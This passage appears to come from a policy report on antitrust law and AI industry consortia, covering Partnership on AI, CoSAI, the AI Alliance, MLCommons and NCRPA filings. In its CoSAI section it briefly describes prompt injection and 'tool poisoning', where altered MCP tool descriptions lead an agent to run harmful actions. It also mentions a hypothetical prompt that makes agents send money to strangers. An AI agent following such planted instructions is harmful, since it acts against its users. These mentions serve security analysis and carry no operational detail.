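Outsiders can report only what happens in the meetings they attend. In *United States v. Andreas* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of executives who had fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive. The producers had used a trade association as cover for their meetings and drawn up false agendas. Employees of two AI companies could similarly have dinner after a Partnership event, which would give them an innocent reason to be in the same city.

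Outsiders also do not attend everything. Some of the work happens in steering committees, which Partnership on AI's *How We Work* describes as small groups of invited partners and other experts. Outsiders who do attend may not recognise a problem. A disinformation specialist might take a remark that a labelling tool "won't be ready before the spring model" as a technical detail and not notice that it reveals a release date to competitors.

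#### Outsiders' interest in prices and release dates

Most of the non-profit partners use AI products or speak for people who do, so they have no reason to want higher prices. But some are less independent of the companies than their non-profit status suggests. The partners include Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and Software.org, a foundation set up by a software trade association.

Outsiders are a much weaker check on agreements to slow product development. Some of them want AI companies to slow down, for reasons unrelated to profit. The Future of Life Institute, another partner, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. As Lawfare argues, a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem of safety cooperation most acutely. If labs discussed a pause at a Partnership meeting, several of the outsiders who are supposed to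 deter collusion might encourage them.

Facial recognition shows how this could happen. In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft, both partners and well-known sellers of the technology, separately announced temporary halts to selling it to police in the United States. If they had instead made a joint promise at the Partnership, civil rights groups would have welcomed it, but a police department could have sued them for agreeing, as competitors, not to sell to it.

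#### An agenda further from commerce

The Partnership chooses topics that need perspectives from several sectors, and much of its work covers AI-generated media, bias, the effects of AI on workers and similar subjects. Rivals discussing how newsrooms should label synthetic images have little reason to mention prices. This influence on topics is probably the most useful effect of mixed membership, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting misconduct.

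Some of its subjects, however, are closer to commerce. It has published guidance on how companies should release foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on, and labs compete partly on when and how they release them. It also advises AI companies on how to treat the workers who label training data. If labs that hire through the same suppliers compared what they pay, they would be exchanging wage information, and an agreement between employers to fix wages is usually illegal per se.

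The outsiders have not steered the agenda towards the companies' market power either. In October 2020, a House antitrust subcommittee concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, which had all been on the Partnership's founding board, were monopolies. A week later, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies and had formed no steering committee on it (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020).

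### Access Now's year inside

The best evidence on whether outsiders can influence the companies comes from Access Now, an international digital rights group that joined in 2019. Its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. Access Now resigned on October 13, 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never adopt that position.

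Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest, and said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced other corporate decisions. She declined to name the companies involved in that work, so outsiders could not check her claim. VentureBeat also reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

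Access Now's account is limited evidence because it comes from one group and covers one year. The group was also asking for something that a body with facial-recognition vendors among its members was unlikely to endorse. But other prominent critics have left too. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, and none of them is on the partner list in the 2025 annual report. They may have left for unrelated reasons, and other rights groups, including the ACLU and Article 19, remain.

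Access Now complained that the companies ignored it but did not say that it had seen them collude. An organisation with no influence over a company can still testify against it, so the resignation is weak evidence about whether outsiders can serve as witnesses. It is much stronger evidence that their objections do little to restrain companies. A threat to leave works only if the other members want the objector to stay. The Partnership had just over 100 members when Access Now resigned and has more today, and the companies did not have to give up anything to keep the Partnership going.

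Funding makes the threat of leaving even more unequal between companies and rights groups. The Partnership loses an annual contribution when a company leaves, but mainly some credibility when a rights group does. Donors cannot attach conditions to a project when their gifts are unrestricted, but the staff still know that companies provide about half the budget. Philanthropic money reduces this dependence. In May 2026, for example, the Partnership announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026).

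### When the convener carries the message

An organisation that brings rivals together can help them collude, even if they never speak to each other directly. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The organisation is the hub, its dealings with each company are the spokes, and the agreement among the companies is the rim. Without a rim, the hub has only separate dealings with each company, which courts usually judge more leniently.

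The cinema operator in *Interstate Circuit* was a hub, and so was the retailer in the more recent *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). Warehouse clubs had begun to sell toys cheaply, and Toys "R" Us wanted the leading toy makers to stop supplying the clubs with the products it sold. No maker wanted to give up a growing outlet while its competitors kept selling there, so Toys "R" Us went from one to the next, passing on assurances that the others would go along. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the retailer had organised an agreement among the makers.

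A hub does not need a selfish motive, although Toys "R" Us was protecting its profits. In a hypothetical case, the Partnership's staff want AI companies to put visible labels on all AI-generated video. Each of five labs privately supports the idea but fears losing users to a competitor whose videos have no label. A staff member calls each lab and says that the other four will start on March 1 if it does too. All five agree. The labs now have an agreement with each other about a product feature and a date, which is the rim, although no two of them have discussed it. They could no longer say that they had acted separately, but a court would probably apply the rule of reason, since labels may help consumers.

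The staff could avoid this by publishing a recommendation to label videos and leaving each lab to decide alone whether and when to follow it. They would also have to keep confidential what each lab told them about its plans. That is hard for people whose job is to build consensus, because the most persuasive thing they can tell a hesitant company is that its competitors have already agreed.

The Partnership gives companies a way to see what others have done. Organisations that support its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered, must contribute a case study on how they apply it. Eighteen have done so, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The practice might look suspicious in another setting, because cartel members also need to check on one another. But the Partnership publishes the studies, and they describe past conduct in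 handling media, not prices. They are more like the public summaries in *Maple Flooring* than the private price quotations in *Container Corporation*.

### Too many members for secrets

The Partnership's mixed membership makes it a poor place to share unpublished vulnerabilities. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a warning, one sent to all 141 other partners would have about a 76% chance of leaking, compared with about 5% in the Forum. Few of those partners could repair the affected model, and some are news organisations, whose job is to publish what they learn. Even the Partnership's annual Partner Forum accepts applications from people outside the membership, according to Partnership on AI's *2025 PAI Partner Forum* (2025).

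The Partnership could set up a small confidential group for security work. To limit leaks, it would have to exclude most of the non-profits, and the group would then closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum. It could keep one or two trusted outsiders as observers, but they would be bound to secrecy and could not easily warn the public.

The Partnership instead produces general advice that anyone can read. One of its 2025 reports, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, concerns AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking travel or changing files. Partnership on AI describes it as a framework for judging when developers should prioritize detecting an agent's failures as they happen. This matters because an agent can do damage before anyone reviews its work. For example, a mistaken bank transfer has to be caught before the money leaves, unlike an error in a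 draft email, which can wait until the user reads it.

Advice of this kind carries little antitrust risk because it favours no company's product, competitors and customers can read it at the same time, and each developer can ignore it. It also benefits from a varied membership, since a consumer group or a bank may know more than a lab about which failures do the most harm. But if a lab discovered that a particular prompt made its competitors' agents send money to strangers, it would need to reach those competitors' security teams within hours, and a framework written for everyone would not help it do so.

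## Open foundations as hosts: the Coalition for Secure AI and the AI Alliance

Partnership on AI invites selected outsiders into its working groups, whereas an open foundation lets anyone read the drafts and propose changes. An open foundation is a non-profit that hosts technical projects under public rules. One such foundation, the standards body OASIS Open, hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The AI Alliance also develops tools in public, but it has no outside host.

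### What a host foundation supplies

Rival companies that start a joint project from scratch have to create a legal entity, hire staff and get every member's lawyers to agree on the rules. A host foundation already has a legal entity, staff and agreed rules. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), even a single sponsor can start a project if it pays the minimum dues, submits a charter and names at least one contributor. OASIS then supplies an administrator, mailing lists and public repositories, which keep every version of a document or program online. Its general antitrust rules also cover the new project.

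The host also brings rules on patents. These matter for antitrust because a company could help write a standard, wait until it is widely adopted and then demand royalties on its patents. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), a federal appeals court held that deceiving a standards body about patent licences could amount to unlawful monopolisation. OASIS therefore requires contributors and board members to promise not to enforce patents that anyone following an approved specification would have to infringe. The promise covers only formal specifications, and CoSAI warns in its white paper template that the OASIS patent provisions do not apply to white papers.

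A neutral host can also make companies more willing to build on a competitor's invention. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Minutes from the W3C (2025), which develops web standards, record a worry among its technical advisers that MCP would not last. According to the minutes, it helped that Anthropic moved MCP's development to a new neutral forum, the Agentic AI Foundation.

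Companies that work through a host are still subject to antitrust law, just as the football teams in *American Needle* were when they licensed through a joint company. The host can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society liable for treble damages because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it. A foundation therefore has good reason to enforce its own rules.

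OASIS is not entirely separate from the companies it hosts, though. CoSAI's *Leadership Team* says that Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, is also on the board of OASIS. He would have a conflict of interest if a complaint about CoSAI reached that board.

### How sponsors govern CoSAI

OASIS Open (2024) announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) on July 18, 2024, with 14 sponsors, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Venables writes in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had worked for a year to assemble the group. Meta joined later, so every member of the Frontier Model Forum has now sponsored CoSAI.

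In its charter, CoSAI (2024) limits its work to the security of AI systems, including protecting them from model theft and from prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into the text a model reads. It excludes misinformation, bias and the use of AI to write malware. This narrow scope also keeps discussions away from prices and launch dates. OASIS lets a project's board clarify or narrow the binding scope but not widen it. However, the scope formally limits only documents intended to become standards.

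The charter also keeps CoSAI's work separate from members' internal projects. Google, for example, may contribute parts of its own security framework but does not have to. A company can therefore take part without revealing its product plans.

Each sponsor may appoint one voting member of the governing board, regardless of how much it pays. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues from $1,300 for a university or non-profit to $70,000 for a "Premier" sponsor, which is about a seventh of what a Forum member appears to pay. The board creates the workstreams, oversees the budget and approves official publications. Non-sponsors have one vote on the board, through a representative of the technical steering committee. That would have been one vote in 15 if all 14 founding sponsors had taken up their seats. By comparison, non-profits hold half the votes on Partnership on AI's board.

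The steering committee supervises the technical work. Under the rules CoSAI (2024) adopted a month after its launch, Premier and founding sponsors choose their own representatives. Non-sponsors can hold at most one seat per active workstream, and the sponsors' board decides who fills those seats. No non-sponsor sat on the committee for the first eight months. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told colleagues in March 2025 that OWASP, a software security non-profit, would be the first non-sponsor member.

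Participation is much more open in the four workstreams, which cover the software supply chain, cyber defence, risk governance and the design of AI agents. Anyone may attend meetings or propose changes without paying, and a workstream's leader need not work for a sponsor. Most of these subjects have little to do with commercial decisions. However, CoSAI says the risk governance workstream may produce a "launch rubric" for judging whether an organisation is ready to use AI securely. This would be ordinary guidance unless sponsors promised each other to follow it.

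### One guide from draft to publication

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes nearly 40 threats to systems that use MCP. In one, called tool poisoning, an attacker alters a tool's description so that an AI agent trusts it and runs something harmful.

CoSAI's rules set out four steps for a document like this:

| Step | Time for comment or review | Who can take part | Who decides |
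|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 3 days | Anyone | Workstream leaders |
| Drafting | At least 7 working days for a major change | Anyone can comment, and people who have signed a licence agreement can submit text | Contributors, with silence counting as consent |
| Technical review | 5 days | Steering committee and governing board | Steering committee, by majority vote |
| Final approval | 3 to 5 days, after 14 days' notice to contributors | Governing board | Governing board |

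The early steps can be informal. One proposal in the workstream's repository would require an agent to get separate approval before sending money. The proposer answered "nuh uh" to the template's question about whether the idea is too complex to implement.

Under these rules, an outsider could read the MCP guide before publication and argue for changes but could not vote on the final version. The rules also allow contributors to draft in other tools, such as a shared online document, so a repository may not show every edit. The governing board approved the guide on January 8, 2026, and OASIS Open publicised it on January 27 in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026).

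The guide lists 21 contributors besides its editors, who worked for NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. Anyone could have contributed, but 20 of the 21 were affiliated with companies, five of them with IBM, and the other gave no employer. Participation is free but takes time, and companies can pay their staff to take part.

Anthropic had an interest in how the guide described its protocol, MCP. The guide's editor and two of its contributors were Anthropic employees, as was a co-chair of the steering committee. The guide still describes MCP's weaknesses plainly, including its lack of built-in support for detailed permission checks. This is some evidence that the process can produce candid work when a sponsor has a stake in the result, though Anthropic also gained free help in securing its protocol.

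One recommendation could affect competition more directly. MCP servers are the programs that give an agent access to a service, and the guide advises users of shared servers to choose one run by the service itself, such as GitHub's own server instead of a third party's. This makes sense for security because servers often store passwords and other credentials, but it also steers customers away from independent developers, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a Premier sponsor. If a developer complained, CoSAI could answer that its process had been open to objections and that customers can ignore the advice.

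### The AI Alliance's two corporations

When IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, Weiss (2023) reported that its governance was still undecided and might lead to an external non-profit. In June 2025, the Alliance announced that it had formed two corporations, a 501(c)(3) charity for research and education and a 501(c)(6) trade association for technology and advocacy (AI Alliance, 2025). Because both corporations are its own, the Alliance has to provide for itself much of what CoSAI gets from OASIS.

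The charity charges no membership fee, but the AI Alliance says in its guidance that it expects members to contribute resources. The trade association charges fees and lobbies for open-source AI. In its appeal for members, the AI Alliance warns that regulation could block open-source models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members, one tier down, get a vote for that committee. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects this kind of joint lobbying, which the Frontier Model Forum has chosen to avoid. The AI Alliance probably has two corporations more because of tax law than antitrust law, since a charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

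IBM has become the dominant presence on the AI Alliance's two boards. The original plan was for Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta to chair both corporations together. The Alliance's *Leadership* page now lists Annunziata as the charity's only chairman and the trade association's only director, and it lists no Meta representative on either board. The charity's other five directors come from start-ups and non-profits, including MLCommons. With so few large competitors, the boards are a poor place to form a cartel, but IBM's rivals also have less reason to regard the Alliance as neutral.

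The Alliance divides its technical projects into "Core" projects, which it governs itself, and "Supported" projects, which stay under the control of the member that brought them. A Supported project's code may be public even though one company decides which changes to accept.

The Alliance also plans to go well beyond guidance. Its Project Tapestry is meant to bring together model developers, data providers and owners of computing infrastructure to build an open-source foundation for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under a country's own control. A jointly built model could add a competitor to the market, but the market could lose competitors if participants agreed to abandon their own models. Tapestry therefore needs more antitrust care than a security guide does.

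### How openness lowers the risk

OASIS requires a project to hold its official technical discussions on public tools and forbids anyone to delete contributors' posts. Customers, competitors and enforcers can read the record, and both sides in a lawsuit over a delayed product could search years of drafts and messages. The outsiders at Partnership on AI, by contrast, could describe only the meetings they attended. The OASIS record would still omit private conversations, such as a phone call between two engineers who had met through a workstream.

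A security guide that anyone can download, like the public summaries in *Maple Flooring*, gives sponsors no private knowledge about one another. But openness helps most against a claim of exclusion. A lab outside CoSAI can read the published work and propose changes for free. If it has fewer than ten employees, it can also become a sponsor, with a vote on the governing board, for $2,600 a year. It would struggle to show that CoSAI had denied it anything it needed to compete.

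### Why a public agreement can still be illegal

An agreement among rivals can be illegal even if they make it in public. The engineers who banned competitive bidding had put the ban in their code of ethics. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines over their use of a shared fare database that travel agents could consult. According to the government, the airlines posted fare increases with future start dates, watched how their rivals responded, and adjusted or withdrew the increases until they matched. The airlines settled and accepted limits on announcing fares in advance.

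The same thing could happen in a software repository. An engineer at one AI company might write that the company will switch off a risky agent feature on June 1 if a competitor does too, and an engineer at the competitor might reply "agreed". The repository's openness would make this agreement easier to prove, because a plaintiff's lawyer could find the exchange with a simple search and the OASIS rules would prevent the engineers from deleting it.

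Open membership can also let interested parties recruit new members to swing a vote. In *Allied Tube*, the steel interests won 394 to 390 after recruiting 230 new members. CoSAI is less exposed to this tactic because no company can have more than one vote on its steering committee and volunteers do not vote on final approval, but these rules also keep sponsors in control.

Sponsors can use that control to decide which problems receive attention. This is lawful in itself, and companies naturally pay for work they find useful. For example, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build open defences for AI agents. The group's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, argues that open models extend competition to chips, which NVIDIA sells, and to applications and services. The argument may be right, but a company that earns its money by selling access to a closed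 model would be less likely to make it. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that some large companies were absent at the launch. If they chose not to join, they can't claim they were excluded, but they also won't help write the group's guidance.

Sponsors would face greater antitrust risk if they used their votes to handicap a competitor, for example by rejecting a non-sponsor's safer product for commercial reasons. OASIS partly guards against this by barring a project's board from giving any one product that implements a specification exclusive or privileged status. That rule would not stop sponsors from writing a specification that only their own products could easily meet.

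### What does not belong in a public repository

Open repositories suit general defensive advice, which helps many readers and gives attackers little information they could not find elsewhere. The incidents in the MCP guide were already public. One was a flaw in a WordPress plugin that affected more than 100,000 websites. The plugin's developers had released a fix nearly seven months before CoSAI's board approved the guide.

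Posting a warning about a live attack in a repository would inform attackers and defenders at the same time, and nobody could then delete the post under the normal rules. An official CoSAI release would also be too slow, since the notice to contributors alone takes 14 days.

A lab also cannot easily use a public project to get advice on an unreleased model, because it would have to disclose competitively sensitive information about what the model can do and perhaps when it will be ready. Publishing a launch plan could also look like a signal to competitors. The lab could instead ask a general question, such as how to contain an agent that is good at finding software flaws, but the volunteers could not test their answer on the unreleased model.

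## MLCommons: open membership and notice to the government

MLCommons produces benchmarks, which are standard tests that let buyers compare AI products. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how quickly computer systems train and run AI models. A newer one, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. Like CoSAI, MLCommons lets outsiders join much of its work, and it also files notices with the government naming its members. These notices limit what MLCommons and its members would have to pay if they lost certain antitrust cases.

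### Who can join and who can vote

MLCommons has more than 125 members and offers membership "on a non-discriminatory basis" to companies, academics, non-profits, governments and individuals. MLCommons' *Get Involved* gives these main terms:

| Member | Annual fee | Joining fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
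| University faculty member | None | None | Yes, after six months |
| Non-profit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Organisation with fewer than 10 employees | None | None | No |
| Individual | None | None | No |

MLCommons announced that its fees would rise on June 1, 2025, so a new member probably pays more than this.

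As with CoSAI, open membership makes a claim of exclusion hard to prove. Individuals and the smallest organisations need the board's approval to join, which leaves some room for favouritism. But a start-up the board rejected could still join the AILuminate working group, which does not require membership. Organisations on US export-control lists may take part only in MLCommons' open projects.

Large non-profits pay MLCommons as much as large companies do but cannot vote. MLCommons therefore relies much less on civil society groups to restrain its corporate members than Partnership on AI does.

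### How a notice works

MLCommons files its notices under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, or NCRPA. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to encourage joint research, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

The NCRPA defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" that two or more parties carry out for certain purposes, so they do not have to set up a separate company. The purposes include running experiments, testing engineering techniques, building prototypes, making a product, and collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information. Developing a benchmark appears to qualify, because consortium members write test questions, try them on AI systems and compare the results.

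Filing a notice involves five steps:

1. The parties sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, one of them notifies the Justice Department and the FTC on behalf of all. The filing names every party and describes the venture's nature and objectives. If the venture will make a product, the filing must also give the parties' nationalities and say who controls them.
3. Justice Department staff check whether the description is adequate and whether it reveals an antitrust problem.
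4. Within 30 days of the filing, the department publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential.
5. Protection begins on publication, or after 30 days if the department is late.

Publishing the notice does not mean the government approves the venture. The Department of Justice's instructions to its staff, titled *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, direct them to prepare the notice even if they open an inquiry into the venture. In a later lawsuit, neither side can use the agencies' handling of the filing as evidence that the venture was lawful or unlawful.

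The venture must file again within 90 days of any change in its membership. Agency staff read the update alongside earlier filings, because new members can change the antitrust risk. The risk of a research project among three small firms, for example, would change if the two market leaders joined. The venture also needs another filing to protect a new activity, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of a notification.

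### What the filer gains

Some of the NCRPA's benefits apply without a filing. Courts must judge a contract to carry out a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win by arguing that it is illegal per se. The venture can also recover its legal fees if it defeats a claim that was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Under ordinary antitrust law, only winning plaintiffs can recover their fees.

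Filing a notice adds the limit on damages. Suppose customers prove that a benchmark project's unlawful conduct cost them $120 million. The court would award them $120 million if a notice covered the conduct and triple that amount, $360 million, if not. They would recover their legal fees in either case.

The NCRPA also normally adds interest from the date of the injury, which ordinary antitrust plaintiffs rarely receive. At 4% a year for five years, interest would raise the $120 million award to about $146 million, still only about 40% of the trebled sum.

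The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust laws and to damages suits by states. It reduces the risk of refusing to settle. In the earlier example of four labs, the one that did not settle owed $1.2 billion. If a notice had covered the labs' conduct, that lab would have owed about $200 million plus interest.

A court can order the members to end unlawful conduct despite a notice. The limit on damages does not apply if the conduct violates an existing antitrust order against the venture.

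### What the NCRPA excludes

The NCRPA's definition of a joint venture leaves out eight kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it;
- restricting or requiring the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products, with narrow exceptions for what the venture itself produces;
- restricting members' other research or what they do with outside inventions, unless this is reasonably required to protect proprietary information;
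- dividing up a market;
- exchanging information about production outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably requires it;
- restricting or requiring production outside the venture;
- using existing facilities for the venture's production, unless it involves a new product or technology;
- restricting members' other activities in ways that the venture does not reasonably require.

Excluded conduct is not necessarily illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it, including treble damages. The exceptions for necessary information give members some flexibility. For example, companies in a benchmark project could probably discuss what a test costs to run, because they have to budget for it, but they would have no such reason to discuss what they charge customers.

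A promise to delay a model's release would fall outside the NCRPA because it restricts the provision of a product. Felstead similarly concludes that the NCRPA may not cover agreements to pause AI development, since the act excludes restrictions on output. An agreement to stop training new models would also restrict the members' other research. A notice therefore does not protect the kind of agreement that subscribers alleged in their September 2026 lawsuit.

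### MLCommons' filings in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons first notified the agencies on September 15, 2020, and has since reported changes in its membership. The Department of Justice published one of these updates in the Federal Register on March 26, 2026, as *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. It had published similar notices in March 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

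| MLCommons filed | Federal Register published | Parties joining | Parties leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | March 18, 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| August 5, 2025 | August 18, 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| October 30, 2025 | January 2, 2026 | 21 | 13 |
| January 29, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 18 | 2 |

Of the 67 new parties, 47 were individuals, so much of this paperwork concerns people with no market power. The October filing also included much larger companies, such as Amazon, which joined, and Alibaba, which was among the 13 parties that left.

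MLCommons files about every three months, so it can report a batch of changes before any of them is more than 90 days old. The government published the last two of these notices 64 and 56 days after MLCommons filed, missing the 30-day deadline both times. The delay should not have reduced MLCommons's protection after the first 30 days.

All four notices report no change in MLCommons' planned activity. AILuminate's first full version came out in December 2024, more than four years after the original filing. The limit on damages therefore covers AILuminate only if MLCommons had already described its work broadly enough to include safety testing.

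### Why members of standards bodies get less protection

The 2004 amendment covers organisations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, aim for consensus, and offer due process and a way to appeal. Courts automatically apply the rule of reason to these organisations, which can also limit the damages they may owe by filing within 90 days of starting work on a standard. They do not have to list their members or report membership changes.

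This simpler filing gives members much less protection. The FTC notes that the legal definition of a standards organisation does not include the parties participating in it. The NCRPA preserves the ordinary liability of outside participants who took part directly in unlawful standards work and whose businesses were likely to benefit from it.

If an engineering society that had filed a notice sent a misleading letter like the one in *Hydrolevel*, the society would owe only actual damages, but the company whose executive had helped arrange the letter would still face treble damages. With a proven loss of $120 million, the society's exposure would be $120 million and the company's $360 million.

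MLCommons avoids this difference by filing as a joint venture with its members as parties. It has to keep reporting new members, but the limit on damages can also cover them. Large AI companies have good reason to prefer this arrangement, since they usually have far more money at risk than the consortium.

The NCRPA excludes more activities for joint ventures than for standards work, where it excludes only agreements on prices, market division and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information. A consortium that mainly writes standards might therefore accept weaker protection for its members in exchange for simpler filings and broader coverage of its work.

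### How AILuminate limits the risk

Besides filing a notice, which reduces the cost of losing a lawsuit, a consortium can make a lawsuit less likely through the design of its benchmark. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, tests a model with prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and hate speech. Automated evaluators judge the answers, and the model receives a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons has since added a French version and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks.

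MLCommons publishes the standard that defines an unsafe answer, so a company can object if a rule seems to favour a rival's model. It keeps the official test prompts secret, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to recognise them. Every model faces the same test, so the companies that help design AILuminate have less opportunity to give themselves an advantage. These features resemble the objective judgment and unbiased procedure that the Supreme Court, in *Allied Tube*, wanted from private standards.

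AILuminate also leaves commercial decisions to each company. A lab whose model receives a "Fair" grade can still release it, and a customer can decide whether that grade is good enough.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publicising unofficial results, including results from part of a test. This prevents a company from running the test 20 times and advertising only its best score, or from giving a competitor's model an incomplete test and publishing a bad score.

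But rivals can also break antitrust law by agreeing to keep useful information from customers. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to decide whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding that the refusal was unlawful. MLCommons has a better defence because it publishes official results and leaves customers free to use other tests. The defence would weaken if members used the publicity rule to hide an accurate but embarrassing score.

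The rule for MLPerf is less strict. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let a company publish a result that MLCommons has not reviewed if the company labels it unverified. But only members and test partners can submit results for review. If customers insisted on reviewed results, a hardware maker outside MLCommons would have to join or become a test partner, and it could complain that the membership fee raised its costs.

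MLPerf's review process also gives competitors some private information, because companies that submit results check one another's entries before publication. Some entries concern hardware not yet on sale. Reviewers need the results to find mistakes, but a company could also use them to price its own product. A benchmark may therefore need confidentiality rules for the weeks before publication, even if its own rules are entirely public.

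### Could the Frontier Model Forum file a notice?

The Forum's members exchange information about weaknesses in their models under a written agreement from 2025. It is unclear whether the Forum has ever filed an NCRPA notice for this work. Filing one would reveal little, since the public notice would name companies already known to be members and describe their work only in general terms.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the NCRPA's notification process "will generally not be available" for fast-moving AI security work, where formal contracts are often unhelpful or inappropriate. Its writers support a bill to create a new antitrust exemption, so they have some reason to stress the limits of existing law. But two parts of the NCRPA support their point. Felstead notes that the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason covers people "making or performing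 a contract", and the deadline for a notice runs from a written agreement. An engineer who calls a friend at another lab about a new attack may have neither a contract nor a written agreement.

The Forum's members are in a different position because they have already signed an agreement. The NCRPA expressly covers the exchange of research information and does not require a new contract or filing for each exchange. One notice could therefore cover many urgent warnings, as long as they fell within the activity it described. The Forum would also have little to update, because it has announced no new member since 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify as joint ventures.

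How well the NCRPA fits depends on what the members share. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards, along with the results of attempts to reproduce it, looks like research information. A list of customer accounts that one lab suspects of adversarial distillation looks more like operational data, and a court might not treat it as research or production information. If the labs agreed to block the same customers, they would be restricting the provision of their services, which the NCRPA excludes.

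The 90-day filing deadline may be a greater obstacle. The Forum announced its agreement on March 28, 2025, so the deadline passed on June 26 at the latest. If the Forum did not file in time, its members could sign a new agreement and file a notice for it. A plaintiff might then argue that the new agreement was merely new paperwork for the old venture.

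## Meeting rules: agendas, lawyers and minutes

An NCRPA notice can reduce what members pay after a violation, but it doesn't stop an engineer from mentioning a launch date on a call. To prevent such disclosures, consortia rely on an antitrust policy, a set of written rules on what members may discuss and how they run meetings. These policies are very similar across industries. They are meant to keep commercial talk out of meetings and to leave a record that members can later show a court.

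### From agenda to minutes

The organiser usually circulates an agenda before the meeting. The *Antitrust Policy* of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, tells participants to stick to it. An agenda gives the chair an easy reason to cut off a digression, and a lawyer who reads it in advance can remove a risky item. In court, an agenda is evidence of why the rivals met, but it is weak by itself because the lysine cartel had agendas too. It is more convincing if the slides, emails and minutes match it. Guest speakers can also cause trouble, so the *Antitrust Policy* (2019) of the OPC Foundation, which maintains industrial-automation standards, asks organisers to warn speakers about the rules while they prepare.

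The meeting then opens with an antitrust statement. Hyperledger, a group of blockchain projects at the Linux Foundation, starts every meeting by showing a notice that industry competitors are taking part and must keep to the agenda. The notice takes little time. ToIP, a group working on digital trust, set aside five minutes at a meeting on AI for the notice, a welcome, introductions and a review of the agenda. In a lawsuit, the notice helps show that the consortium did not invite an improper remark and makes it harder for the speaker to claim ignorance.

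A participant who hears something improper should not just keep quiet. The law firm Venable warns in its *Model Association Antitrust Compliance Policy* (1999) that an executive who sits silently through an illegal discussion may be criminally responsible, because attendance may imply consent. This reading is cautious because prosecutors must still prove that the executive joined the agreement, but jurors may find the silence hard to explain.

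Policies therefore tell participants to object, and to leave if the discussion continues. The *Antitrust Guidelines* of CLOC, an association for people who run corporate legal departments, add that anyone who leaves should insist that the minutes record it. This advice fits *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a price-fixing case against plasterboard makers. The Supreme Court said that a conspirator can withdraw by acting against the plan and communicating this in a way likely to reach the others. Someone who silently leaves a video call may seem to have lost the connection, so participants have to object before they leave.

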